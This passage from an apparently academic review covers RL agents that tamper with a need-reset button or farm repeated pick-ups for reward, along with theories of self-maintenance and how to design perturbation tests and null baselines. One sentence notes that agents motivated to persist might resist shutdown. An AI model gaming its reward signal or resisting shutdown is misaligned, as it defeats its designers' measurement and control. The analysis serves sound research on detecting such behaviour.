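Every drive between the first and the last appears twice. $D_1$, for example, appears once with the factor $-1$ and once with the factor $+\gamma$, which together make $-(1-\gamma)$. In general $D_t$ ends up with the factor $-(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$. Collecting the terms gives the same sum as for an endless run, with an extra term for the final drive:

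$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left[ D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1} \right] - \gamma^{T-1} D_T$$

The drive is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and $\gamma$ is at most 1. Both subtracted terms are therefore zero or more, and $G \le D_0 = 0.75$. A reset makes the next drive zero, which is still not negative, so the bound also holds for agents that tamper.

Suppose the agent presses the button every ten steps, the needs grow by 1/160 per step, and nothing else relieves them. Between presses, each need climbs from 0 to 0.0625, and the drive climbs to 3 × 0.0625² ≈ 0.012. The agent loses 0.012 in small negative rewards during the climb and the next press returns the same amount, so only the first press of an episode brings a net gain.

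An agent that fails the puzzle can thus earn at most 0.75 in total. An agent that solves DoorKey in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solution, earns about 0.976 from the puzzle. Without discounting, the reward from its needs adds $0.75 - D_T$, so its total exceeds 0.75 whenever its final drive is below 0.976. A final drive that low is likely when needs grow slowly, because the route to the goal includes a pick-up and a door, but the walk itself can raise the drive when needs grow fast.

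Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each puzzle by finding the shortest solution and replaying it with the needs switched on. Its return exceeded the ceiling on every layout except for 35 in DoorKey at the fastest growth rate, 1/20. Dropping the key and picking it up again once raised the lowest return in that setting to 0.966. In the settings with a reset, the best routes Metoyer found involved pressing the button once or twice before solving the puzzle, and earned at least 1.462. Metoyer used full knowledge of the layout to find these routes, which the agents lacked, but the agents without a reset had the same limited view and mostly succeeded.

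### Why the learner failed anyway

The ceiling limits how much the agent can earn from its needs, but the agent may still reach that limit easily. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, and they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum available from their needs. Their total return was about 0.7, less than half the return from the best routes.

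They did this while choosing actions almost at random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and with seven actions it cannot exceed 1.946. The agents with the reset in DoorKey had median entropies of 1.84 to 1.94. A fully random agent presses the button on one step in seven, or about 91 times in a full episode, which is probably enough to keep all three needs low.

Metoyer proposes that, because a near-random policy already collects most of the relief, the agent mainly learns when to press from the rest of the need signal. The relief also arrives constantly, while a near-random agent seldom reaches the goal. Normalisation makes each advantage relative to the others in its batch, so on this account frequent relief may obscure the occasional success.

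The training logs fit the first part of this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but later failed, only 7 had partly learned the puzzle before their success declined. The rest seem to have reached the goal by chance and never learned from it. The part about normalisation is harder to assess. Agents with the reset also failed without normalisation, but so did all 20 runs trained on the puzzle's reward alone. Metoyer tested neither part directly and used only one setting for PPO's bonus for random behaviour. That setting could matter a great deal for policies this close to random.

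An incentive analysis examines the best policy, which here solves the puzzle, so it would not have revealed the failure. A designer who relies on a capped reward also needs to know how much reward a learner can collect before it has learned anything.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then subtracted a cost for each press, in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
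|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.061 | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.043 | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.010 | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.000 | 22 |

In a smaller version of the puzzle, simple enough to solve exactly, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty for pressing exceeds 0.0114. Metoyer had predicted that with a penalty of 0.1, only 3 of the 20 agents would solve the puzzle and the other 17 would go on tampering. Instead, every run succeeded, although seven agents still pressed at least once per episode and learning was slower than without a reset.

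The penalty for random behaviour may explain the jump. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in these runs, an agent that presses on one step in seven loses about 0.14 over a full episode at a penalty of 0.01 per press, which leaves most of the 0.75. At a penalty of 0.1 it loses about 1.4, more than it can ever earn from the needs, so a near-random agent loses reward overall until it changes its behaviour. Metoyer tested no penalties in between. The penalty works much as the energy penalty on movement did for the spinning Reacher arm.

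### Farming without a profit

Farming was a separate problem, and Metoyer's evidence for it comes from runs without the reset. In DoorKey with normalisation on, farming became more common as needs grew faster. None of 20 agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 4 did at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. In recordings of the agents trained at 1/20, about half of all actions were attempts to pick up or drop something.

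Grabbing the key kept the grasp need low, but the other two needs stayed near their maximum, and the agents' return from their needs was negative, between −1.54 and −1.27. Ending the episode early can reduce such losses, and some agents in EVAAA ended their own episodes. Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for every event, with no ceiling, and turned normalisation off. All 20 agents collected the bonus repeatedly, with about 297 pick-ups and a return of 77 per episode. The capped reward removed this gain but didn't reliably stop the behaviour.

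A set point in the middle of the range also discourages an agent from repeating the rewarded event, because overshooting the set point brings a negative reward. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) shows that this penalty grows with the excess. In Metoyer's work, needs stop at zero, so a surplus pick-up brings neither reward nor penalty. The penalty works only if the event really changes the variable. An animal that spits its food out never becomes too full, so it is never penalized for overshooting.

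### The predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four rounds of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed. The failures included the prediction about the penalty of 0.1 and the prediction that agents would also farm in KeyCorridor. Agents there did repeat pick-ups early in training, with a median peak of 28 per episode at the fastest growth rate, but nearly all of them stopped, and every run solved the puzzle.

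Three failed predictions were about why agents farm. Metoyer used a formula for the incentive to farm, based on how much drive a drop-and-grab loop saves, to predict that heavier discounting would cut the number of farmers to at most 2 in 10, but 7 in 10 still farmed, the same number as before. If agents farm because they get stuck in it before they find the goal, starting them in the goal room early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 farmed with this head start and 9 of 20 without it. Metoyer also expected larger bonuses to produce more farming when normalisation was off, but no agent farmed at any bonus size.

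The homeostatic part of the reward, in which needs grow back, did not measurably speed up learning. If growing needs create urgency, agents with them should learn faster than agents whose needs never grow back, but the median run first solved DoorKey after about 312,000 steps with growing needs and 283,000 without. Metoyer concluded that the needs had helped because they rewarded the agent once for the key and once for the door. These two rewards are hints from the designer about how to solve the task.

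Of the three remaining failed predictions, one was that many agents would partly learn the puzzle and then lose it. The other two failed because of how Metoyer counted loops.

### Loop detectors need a baseline

Metoyer labelled an agent a farmer if it made more than five repeated pick-ups or door changes per episode. Agents that had learned nothing exceeded this threshold. With normalisation off, agents trained only on the puzzle's reward, which gives no reward for pick-ups, still made a median of 5.69 pick-ups per episode. In one control, Metoyer rewarded each event only once, so there was nothing to farm, yet all 10 agents counted as farmers under the rule. Replays showed that they were only prolonging their episodes. In the settings with a reset, up to 20 of 20 runs also met the rule, and Metoyer rejected those labels.

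The label for tampering had the same fault. Runs were labelled as tampering if they had more than five presses per episode. All 80 DoorKey runs with the reset met this threshold, but a random agent would have pressed about 91 times. Presses per step are more informative. At the slow growth rate with normalisation on, the agents pressed on 6 per cent of steps, well below the 14 per cent expected by chance. At the fast rate, they pressed on 27 per cent of steps.

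Dividing by the number of steps inflates the rate for agents that finish quickly. An agent that picks up the key once and solves the puzzle in 20 steps makes 0.05 pick-ups per step, while one that wanders for 640 steps and picks it up 5.69 times makes 0.009. A detector should therefore leave out the first occurrence of an event, which the task may require, and compare the repeats with those of a random null agent over an equally long episode. It can also compare agents with others for which the action has no effect. At slow growth without normalisation, agents pressed the button on 9.6 per cent of steps when it reset their needs and on 8.1 per cent when it did nothing, so the reset accounts for very little of the pressing.

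A difference from random behaviour needs careful reading as well. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a sign of control. They compare the entropy $H$ of the states an agent visits, a measure of their variety, with that of a random agent:

$$f = \left| \frac{H_{\text{agent}} - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}} \right|$$

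They reason that a random agent cannot respond to what happens, so a large $f$ shows that the agent is exerting control. In one of their games, the goal is to catch butterflies. On a crowded map, a random agent catches most of them by accident, so an agent trained to maximise $f$ learned to avoid them, which set it further apart from the random agent. An agent that always stands still can differ from a random one without sensing anything, so a loop detector also needs an open-loop null agent.

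### The dark room problem

An agent can tamper with a signal only if it has access to it. An agent built to avoid surprise may not need to tamper, because it can go somewhere where nothing happens. Critics raise this objection to the free-energy principle, Karl Friston's theory that living things act to keep their sensations unsurprising. The surprise of a sensation $s$ is $-\ln p(s)$, which is high when the sensation is improbable.

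1. An agent acts to make its average surprise as low as possible.
2. The probability of a sensation is the frequency with which it occurs, so average surprise is the entropy $H(S) = -\sum_s p(s) \ln p(s)$.
3. In an empty dark room the same sensation occurs at every moment. Its probability is 1 and the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value.
4. The agent can find such a room and stay there.

It follows that the agent should enter the room and never leave. Animals play and explore, so at least one premise must be false of them. Hunger alone doesn't solve the theory's problem because, as Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *The Dark Room Problem*, hunger in the room is also easy to predict, since it gets worse until the animal dies.

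Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the argument through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, rejects the second premise. Surprise depends on the agent's model $m$, which includes its body, its inherited expectations and what it has learned. The agent should keep the average of $-\ln p(s \mid m)$ low. Suppose a forager's model gives total darkness a probability of 0.01. Every moment in the room has a surprise of about 4.6, however long the darkness lasts. If typical sensations outside have a probability of 0.2, their surprise is about 1.6, and the forager should leave. A cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 0.9 should stay, and Friston notes that such animals exist. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) accordingly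 treats the problem as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

The reply blocks the argument, but the explanation now depends on the agent's model. The theorist Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match. They all minimise surprise and differ only in how they assign probabilities. When they see the same pink blob, one crashes into a barrier, one does nothing, one wanders off to look at a tartan flag and one flees. If any behaviour can count as reducing surprise under some model, the principle alone predicts very little. Friston answers that evolution selects among models and that each environment has one best model. The philosopher Clark objects that many species share a wood, each adapted in its own way, and that somebody still has to specify the niche and the period over which to average.

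Sun and Firestone make the same point, arguing that the claim that animals leave dark rooms because they predict they will leave is either false or so flexible that it could explain anything. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some predictions are deeply ingrained and optimistic. For example, a body that keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine registers hunger as an error, which eating removes. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that exploring now reduces surprise later, though they concede that the free-energy principle is a framework rather than a testable hypothesis.

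In their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone add a drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body requires to the dark room. Every homeostatic prediction would then come true, but people would still want to leave. They also argue that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what the agent desires, so appealing to optimistic predictions brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. In an artificial agent, the designer has to supply this content, for example as an expectation of a full battery, which does the same job as a set point. Without it, minimising surprise gives the agent no reason to recharge.

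In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents that come close to satisfying the second premise. The agents inherit no expectations. Their reward for reaching a state is the logarithm of its probability under a distribution fitted to the states already visited in the episode. This reward produced useful skills in worlds that change by themselves. Agents learned to play Tetris, where new pieces clutter the board unless the player clears them, and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling. Hugessen and colleagues found that an agent with the same objective survived the full 200 steps in Tetris but stood still in a static maze. The static maze is a dark room. The fourth premise fails in Tetris because the game has no such place for the agent to stay.

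In another world that Berseth and colleagues used, enemies chase the agent, which can escape through doors whose positions change between episodes. The agent has to accept more surprise at first to reach a room that the enemies cannot enter. That room is its dark room, and in this world staying there is also the safest thing it can do.

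## What self-maintenance means beyond staying alive

Explaining how an agent that maintains itself differs from one that merely lasts requires an account of what living things do to stay alive, and the main accounts conflict.

### Ashby's ultrastable system

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) tried to explain how a nervous system that obeys ordinary physical laws can produce behaviour that improves with experience. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it or walk almost into it. Later it settles where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby argued that activity alone cannot explain the improvement, since a car with a full tank and no driver will destroy itself sooner if it is set moving than if it stays parked.

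Ashby explained adaptation through ultrastability, which *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) describes as a double feedback. In one loop, the agent senses its surroundings and acts on them, with fixed parameters that determine how it reacts. The other loop runs through the essential variables. When one of them leaves its limits, the parameters keep changing until the agent happens to behave in a way that brings the variable back.

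For example, let $x$ be the gap between an agent's temperature and its set point, and let the agent correct it by the rule

$$x_{t+1} = (1 + ws)\,x_t$$

where $s$ is the agent's parameter and $w$ describes the wiring of its heater and cooler. With $w = 1$ and $s = -0.5$, the gap halves at every step. If someone swaps the wires, $w$ becomes −1 and a gap of 1 degree grows to 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and then 5.1. An agent with a fixed $s$ will overheat. An ultrastable agent with a limit of 5 degrees now picks a new $s$ at random. If it picks 0.5, the gap shrinks to 2.5 and then 1.3, and the agent keeps that value. If it picks a bad value, the gap stays too large and it picks again. It never needs to detect that the wires have changed.

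Ashby built a machine of this kind, the homeostat, from four connected electromagnetic units. Di Paolo later evolved a simulated robot that moved towards light. Its neurons changed their connections only when their activity was too high or too low, and evolution favoured robots that approached the light with normal sensors while keeping their neural activity stable. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, the robot's neurons became unstable and their connections began to change, and eventually the robot approached the light again. The robot had not encountered swapped sensors during its evolution, so it cannot have been following a routine evolved for them.

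Di Paolo also points out that the theory does not make clear how an essential variable can leave its limits without killing the agent. A designer can avoid this problem by setting the limit that triggers a change well inside the lethal one, but random search takes time, and the agent may die before the search finds a good parameter.

### Autopoiesis and precariousness

Ashby took the essential variables as given and, as Lee and colleagues note, deliberately left the organism's material out of his definition of survival. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela wanted to explain how an organism comes to exist at all, and they called their answer autopoiesis, or self-production. *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (Beer, 2020) divides it into two properties: a network of processes makes the components that keep the network going, and the network builds and maintains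 its own boundary. In a cell, the membrane holds in the chemicals that metabolism needs, and metabolism makes the parts that repair the membrane.

Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *The Enactive Approach*, turn this idea into a procedure. A scientist stops one process at a time and records which others stop as a result. For example, unplugging an air conditioner ends the regulation of a room's temperature, so the regulation depends on the air conditioner, whereas turning down the thermostat only changes the temperature. A set of processes is operationally closed if each process depends on another in the set and supports another in the set. The set may still need things from outside, as a plant needs sunlight.

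Closure alone is too easy to achieve to count as self-maintenance. On a grid where each cell stays at rest because its neighbours are at rest, the cells form a closed set, but nothing is maintaining itself. Di Paolo and Thompson therefore also require precariousness, meaning that each process would stop without the rest of the network, even with outside support.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, had already argued that autopoiesis is not enough, because it distinguishes only between survival and disintegration, while an organism can also be doing better or worse. He added adaptivity, an organism's ability to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its own viability. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, name adaptivity and a self-constituted identity as the two things that robots and other embodied AI systems lack.

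Bacteria provide evidence of adaptivity in very simple organisms. Di Paolo and Thompson cite experiments in which some species swim towards a food only if they can metabolise it, although biologists long assumed that bacteria swim towards food in the same way whether or not they need it. A chemical that excites the same sensors as a food but cannot be metabolised does not attract these bacteria. If an experimenter blocks the metabolism of one food, they stop swimming towards it but continue to approach others. Unlike Metoyer's button-pressing agents, these bacteria respond to what the food does for them as well as to the signal.

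### The deflationary view

On a deflationary view, persistence under selection is all there is to explain. Things that last are common because the others have disappeared, and "self-maintenance" would be a flattering name for stability. Ashby used this reasoning when he argued that successful organisms replace unsuccessful ones because the dead cannot breed, and that stable patterns in a nervous system replace unstable ones because the unstable ones destroy themselves. Di Paolo's lecture makes the related point that an observer can describe a stable system either as blindly obeying its nature or as skilfully returning to equilibrium.

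The view usefully discourages researchers from reading purposes into agents such as PolyWorld's joggers. However, selection explains why lasting things exist without explaining how any one of them lasts. A rock and a bacterium may both survive a week, but only the bacterium depends on its own activity, so poisoning its metabolism will end it. Ashby allowed for this difference, writing that a tendency towards stability would mean little in an inert system but implies self-preservation through behaviour in one as active as the brain.

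A deflationist can accept all this and call it a difference in what the rock and the bacterium can persist through. The two sides then disagree about whether the difference deserves a special name, but they can measure it with the same experiments.

### Three demands and six hard cases

Each theory suggests something a researcher can observe. Ultrastability and adaptivity imply that an agent should change its activity in response to its own condition. Autopoiesis implies that the agent should repair itself after damage, and precariousness implies that it should die if its activity stops.

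| Case | Responds to its own condition | Repairs itself | Ends if its activity stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Hardly | After a light draught | Yes |
| Thermostat | Responds to the room | No | No |
| Glider | Reacts, but without regulating | Rarely | Yes |
| Parasite | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent whose energy the experimenter tops up | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |

A candle flame meets some of the demands of self-maintenance. Its heat vaporises wax and the burning vapour supplies the heat, so the two processes form a closed and precarious loop. But a flame doesn't burn more slowly when the wax is running out, and it does nothing to find more. *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) finds precariousness in hurricanes and sand dunes too, and treats life as an extreme case of something widespread in nature. On that view, there may be no sharp line between a flame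 and a cell, and a researcher should expect some agents to meet the demands only in part.

A thermostat responds well to the room's temperature, but it doesn't depend on that temperature to stay intact. If someone unplugs it, the room cools and the thermostat is undamaged. It would come closer to self-maintenance if it ran on a battery that failed in the cold and it kept that battery warm.

A tapeworm maintains itself even though it has no gut and absorbs food that its host has digested. The host's digestion is an outside condition, like sunlight for a plant. The tapeworm still has to absorb the food and build its own tissue, and it dies if it stops. PolyWorld's cannibals likewise lived on energy that the program gave to newborns, but they had to act to get it.

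The topped-up agent differs from the parasite because it stays alive whatever it does. Suppose its battery loses 1 unit per step and the experimenter adds 30 units whenever the charge falls to 20. An agent that does nothing then lives forever, so a long life isn't evidence that an agent maintains itself, even one that forages well. If the experimenter instead adds half a unit at every step, an idle agent that starts with 50 units dies after 100 steps. An agent that lives longer must be supplying the extra energy itself. The importance of outside help therefore depends on how much of the work it leaves to the agent.

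### What a glider can survive

Researchers have studied the glider more precisely than any other hard case. It is a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, an on cell stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on if exactly three are. A glider has five on cells, and its pattern repeats every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, also counts the 17 off cells around these five as part of the glider, because the pattern would break up if they were on.

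Another 24 cells surround this enlarged glider. Each can be on or off, which gives $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible arrangements. Beer tried every arrangement on both of the glider's forms, the wedge and the rocket, which alternate as it moves.

| | Wedge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangements that destroy the glider | 99.57% | 99.87% |
| Arrangements it survives | 72,440 | 22,496 |
| Of these, arrangements that leave its course unchanged | 8,320 | 15,456 |

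The remaining survivable arrangements change the glider's form, orientation or direction. Surviving one step does not mean the glider has recovered. When Beer let the surrounding cells develop under the normal rules, only 4,458 of the wedge's 72,440 survivors lasted a second step, and 2,241 lasted more than ten. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues disturbed many self-maintaining patterns in the Game of Life and also found that resilience is rare.

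Beer nevertheless used the glider to question whether Di Paolo needed to add adaptivity to autopoiesis. A disturbance that a glider survives leaves it in a particular state, and that state determines which disturbances it can survive next. He argued that the glider therefore implicitly values some situations above others, and that adaptivity needs no separate mechanism. This is a good argument against looking for a special regulating part, because Di Paolo defines adaptivity by what an agent does, and ordinary dynamics could produce that behavior. But the glider does nothing to reduce its vulnerability. It can survive about three times as many disturbances in its wedge form as in its rocket form, yet an undisturbed wedge still turns into a rocket at the next step, whatever is approaching.

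The number of gliders can rise even while existing ones are being destroyed. In Beer's simulations of random grids, almost all the gliders present at the start were destroyed in the first step. For a wide range of starting densities, the number of gliders still rose quickly and peaked around step 60, because other cells kept forming new ones.

### Bodies that the simulator maintains

A typical simulated forager has an energy level that drains, but its eyes and legs never wear out. The program stores the agent's body as a set of numbers and copies them from one step to the next, whatever the agent does. It also deletes the agent when its energy reaches zero. If a programmer removed that rule, the agent would keep walking even at an energy of −50, because none of its parts depend on energy.

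*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) calls a limit of this kind extrinsic, because somebody outside the system decides when it counts as dead. An intrinsic limit arises from the system's own organisation. For example, a glider in the Game of Life dies when its pattern falls apart, without any rule that defines its death. The paper derives the glider's viability region from the glider and two rings of surrounding cells, 78 cells in all. About $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ arrangements have a glider at the centre, and only 0.13 per cent of those still contain that glider one step later.

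Even this boundary depends partly on a choice. Beer and colleagues treat any disruption of the glider's organisation as death. If they had counted a glider that immediately re-formed as a survivor, the region would have had a different shape. Anyone who tests for repair should likewise decide beforehand how badly damaged an agent can be and still count as the same agent. Beer and colleagues also note that a glider cannot sense the outer ring of cells, although those cells help determine whether it will survive. An agent can stay viable without sensing its limits if it can sense something that varies with them, but its behaviour may then be more fragile.

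Di Paolo and Thompson set a stricter standard, which even the glider may not meet. They argue that a computer model of an autonomous system is no more autonomous than a model of a river is wet. A programmer can add a rule that makes the agent's parts decay, but the computer keeps that rule running without the agent's help. In a living cell, the machinery itself is always breaking down. Full autonomy may therefore require a material system, although they consider the limits of modelling an open question.

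One reply is that a simulation's rules serve as its physics, and no living cell has to maintain the laws of physics. The glider supports this reply, since the computer supplies only the rule for individual grid cells and the glider exists only as long as its pattern holds. But most artificial life agents are not built this way. If the strict standard is right, they all fail it, so it cannot distinguish an agent that regulates its energy from one that runs in circles.

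### The argument for vulnerable bodies

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle option, simulated agents whose bodies the world can damage. The paper calls an agent sensitive if the state of the world can alter its sensors, policy or actuators (the parts that carry out its actions). An agent is vulnerable to the extent that such changes make it more likely to enter a terminal state, which no action can get it out of.

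Ordinary reinforcement learning also has terminal states, but the simulator then resets the agent and the world, and learning continues. Christov-Moore and colleagues want death without a reset. They also suggest putting the rest of the body at risk. A designer could blur an agent's vision as damage accumulates, weaken its motors when its energy is low, disable a joint, or let its policy network degrade unless the agent acts to prevent it.

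Their argument runs as follows.

1. A vulnerable, mortal agent drifts towards terminal states unless it acts.
2. To last a long time in an unpredictable world, it has to keep many future options open and under its control. They measure this by empowerment, roughly the influence of an agent's actions on its future states.
3. Keeping options open as circumstances change favours a model of causes and effects, which carries over to new situations, over fixed responses.
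4. Other agents affect which options remain, so it can pay to protect their ability to act, and this can grow into care for them.

The joggers in the early PolyWorld populations are a difficulty for the third step because they were mortal, yet survived without using any model of their world. Christov-Moore and colleagues could reasonably answer that PolyWorld was not open-ended and that its agents' senses could not wear out. But that answer means vulnerability favours regulation only in a world where fixed routines fail.

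The fourth step has a similar weakness. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an experiment in which two agents had to regulate themselves to survive. Agents that could only observe their partner's condition did not help it. They helped only when the partner's deviation from its set point counted towards their own drive, and the designers had to build in that link. Christov-Moore and colleagues also concede that agents motivated to persist might resist being shut down, though they think powerful agents with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

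Their proposal is still useful for testing, because a researcher can observe whether an agent with a damageable body repairs the damage.

### A working standard

For simulated agents, a workable standard gives up the requirement that an agent produce its own body and keeps the three observable demands. An agent maintains itself, with respect to stated essential variables and over a stated range of conditions, if it does all of the following:

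1. **It responds to its condition.** When an essential variable changes and the surroundings stay the same, the agent's actions change in a way that tends to bring the variable back.
2. **It recovers.** After a disturbance or injury that leaves recovery possible, the agent's own actions return the essential variables to their safe range. If its body can be damaged, it also repairs the damage or changes its behaviour to compensate.
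3. **Its survival depends on its activity.** If an idle policy takes over the same body in the same world, the essential variables leave the viability region.

The last condition is the easiest to check. Let $\tau(\pi, h, W)$ be the number of steps that policy $\pi$ stays in the viability region of world $W$ when it starts in condition $h$, and let $\pi_0$ be the idle policy. The condition requires

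$$\tau(\pi_0, h, W) \ll \tau(\pi, h, W)$$

The topped-up agent fails because both lifetimes are unlimited.

No single condition is enough. An agent that eats whatever it meets will recover from a sudden loss of energy without detecting the loss, and it will starve if it stops moving. It therefore meets the conditions on recovery and dependence, but it fails the first condition because it behaves the same way when it is full. The grass-following agent described by Wang and colleagues is probably of this kind, because its approximate formula did not use its energy.

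Because agents can tamper with their own signals, all three conditions apply to the essential variables rather than to the agent's signals of them. A claim of self-maintenance also has to state the range of circumstances it covers. Di Paolo's robot regained its ability to find light after he swapped its sensors, but that isn't evidence that it could find light with one sensor missing.

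## Designing perturbations that break a fixed routine

Each of the three conditions for self-maintenance concerns what an agent would do if something were different, so a recording of an undisturbed life cannot show whether the agent meets any of them. A researcher has to change something. A perturbation suite is a planned set of changes to the world, the body or the senses, used to test whether the agent still maintains itself. If the changes are badly chosen, agents that regulate nothing can pass and agents that do regulate can fail.

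### Building the suite

1. List what the suspected routine relies on. For an agent that walks in circles, the list might include where the food grows, how long it takes to regrow, and where the walls are.
2. Change one item at a time. If the food moves and also regrows more slowly, the agent's death does not show which of the two it relied on.
3. Confirm that the changed world is survivable by running a reference agent in it, such as a planner that knows the whole map. If the reference agent dies too, the world may simply be too harsh.
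4. Run null agents in every world. Useful ones include an agent that acts at random, one that repeats a single action, one that replays actions recorded from another run, and the best fixed cycle the researcher can find.
5. Vary the timing and the size of each change.
6. Combine changes that the agent survived separately.
7. Score the recovery of the essential variables as well as survival.

For the last step, let $B$ be the range in which the essential variables stayed before the change, and let the change happen at step $t_0$. The recovery time is

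$$T_{\text{rec}} = \min\{\, t \ge t_0 : h_t, h_{t+1}, \dots, h_{t+k} \text{ all lie in } B \,\} - t_0$$

The number $k$ should cover at least one full lap of the agent's routine, because a variable can pass through its old range without staying there. If the variable never stays in that range for $k$ steps in a row, the agent has not recovered, even if it is still alive.

### An example with three food cells

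In a small grid world, an agent can hold up to 10 units of energy. It loses 1 unit at every step and dies as soon as it has none left. Cells A, B and C each hold a plant, and each cell is two steps from the other two. Eating a plant takes no time and gives 4 units of energy, and the plant regrows after 4 steps.

Three agents start on A at step 0 with full energy, having just eaten. The first follows a blind loop that returns to A every 4 steps. The second follows a blind tour that repeatedly visits A, B and C in turn. Both try to eat at every cell they enter. The third is a forager with a sensor for ripe plants and a reading of its own energy. Whenever the reading is 8 or less, it walks to the nearest ripe plant it can see and eats it.

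| Change at step 0 | Blind loop | Blind tour | Forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lives on, energy 6 to 10 | Lives on, energy 8 to 10 | Lives on, energy 6 to 10 |
| The agent loses 4 units of energy | Lives on, energy 2 to 6 | Recovers by step 4 | Recovers by step 4 |
| The plant at A moves away | Dies at step 10 | Lives on | Lives on |
| Plants take 5 steps to regrow | Dies at step 14 | Lives on | Lives on |
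| The plants at A and B both move away | Dies at step 10 | Dies at step 22 | Lives on |
| The food sensor shows nothing | Lives on | Lives on | Dies at step 10 |
| The energy reading sticks at 10 | Lives on | Lives on | Dies at step 10 |

In the unchanged world, the loop and the forager live equally long and keep their energy in the same range. Their results differ when food regrows more slowly. The loop reaches A at step 4, one step before the food has regrown, and finds nothing. At step 8 it has 2 units of energy left, and eating raises that to 6. It arrives too early again at step 12 and runs out of energy at step 14.

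After losing 4 units of energy, an agent following the loop never makes up the deficit, because it gains 4 units per lap and uses 4. It stays alive with its energy between 2 and 6, but a single missed meal would now kill it. Survival is therefore not enough as a score, since the step count would be the same with or without the loss.

The tour survives five of the six changes, the forager four and the loop three. Ranking the agents by the number of changes they survive would put the tour first even though it senses nothing, so robustness alone is the wrong target. Changes to the world test whether an agent can cope, while changes to its senses test whether it uses them. An agent that never uses its senses can't be harmed by the second kind of change.

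The same thing happens in simulated robots. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* compared its blind oscillators with several learned controllers after adding noise to one sensor or fixing its reading at zero or a large constant. These changes didn't affect the oscillators, but the learned controllers got worse, and the one that had been best on most tasks deteriorated rapidly. About 50 random pushes per episode did disturb the oscillators, because a push moves the body whether or not the controller senses anything.

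A reasonable perturbation can fail to expose a fixed routine. Moving two plants exposes the tour immediately, but changing only the regrowth time never exposes it in a survivable world. The tour keeps an agent alive at any regrowth time up to 12 steps. Above 12, the three plants together supply less than 1 unit per step, so no agent can survive indefinitely.

Combining changes can also expose a fixed routine. The tour survives either the loss of plant A or a regrowth time of 7 steps, but with both changes it dies at step 14. The forager lasts until step 58. It sets out only once it sees a ripe plant, and it loses slightly more during the walk than it gains by eating. A reference agent that knows the regrowth time can set out early and live indefinitely, so the world is survivable and the forager dies because of a limit in its policy. Without a reference agent that knows more than the agents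 under test, a researcher might have discarded this world as too harsh.

The timing of a change affects how long the test has to run. An agent following the loop lives 10 more steps if plant A moves just after a meal, but only 6 if it moves just before the next one. A trial that stopped 8 steps after the change would count the agent as a survivor in the first case. When the change is a longer regrowth time, its size makes little difference. The agent dies at step 14 for any regrowth time from 5 to 8 and at step 10 for longer ones. This abrupt failure at even the smallest possible delay suggests that the agent depends on exact timing.

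### What null agents add

An agent that stands on A and tries to eat at every step also lives forever in the unchanged world, so a long life there is not evidence of foraging. To build a replay agent, a researcher records the forager's actions in one world and replays them blindly in a changed one. If the replay agent does as well as the forager, that change did not require the forager to sense anything.

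*τ*-bench tests language-model customer-service agents partly by checking whether they leave a database in the correct state. In some tasks the correct response is to refuse a request, which leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the retail ones. Newer benchmarks are tested with do-nothing agents before publication. In *MultiVerse* (2026), such an agent succeeded on none of the 397 tasks.

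A null agent can also show which parts of a test to repair. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, ran a script that pressed random valid keys ten times on each task. It had already tightened, replaced or dropped four behavioural measures because random key presses passed them too easily. A developer of survival tests could likewise tighten, replace or drop any perturbation that a fixed cycle survives.

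### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how much a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses. Suppose an agent has three responses and may meet 12 disturbances. The table shows the outcomes in groups of four, so response B turns disturbance 5 into outcome 1, disturbance 6 into outcome 2, and so on.

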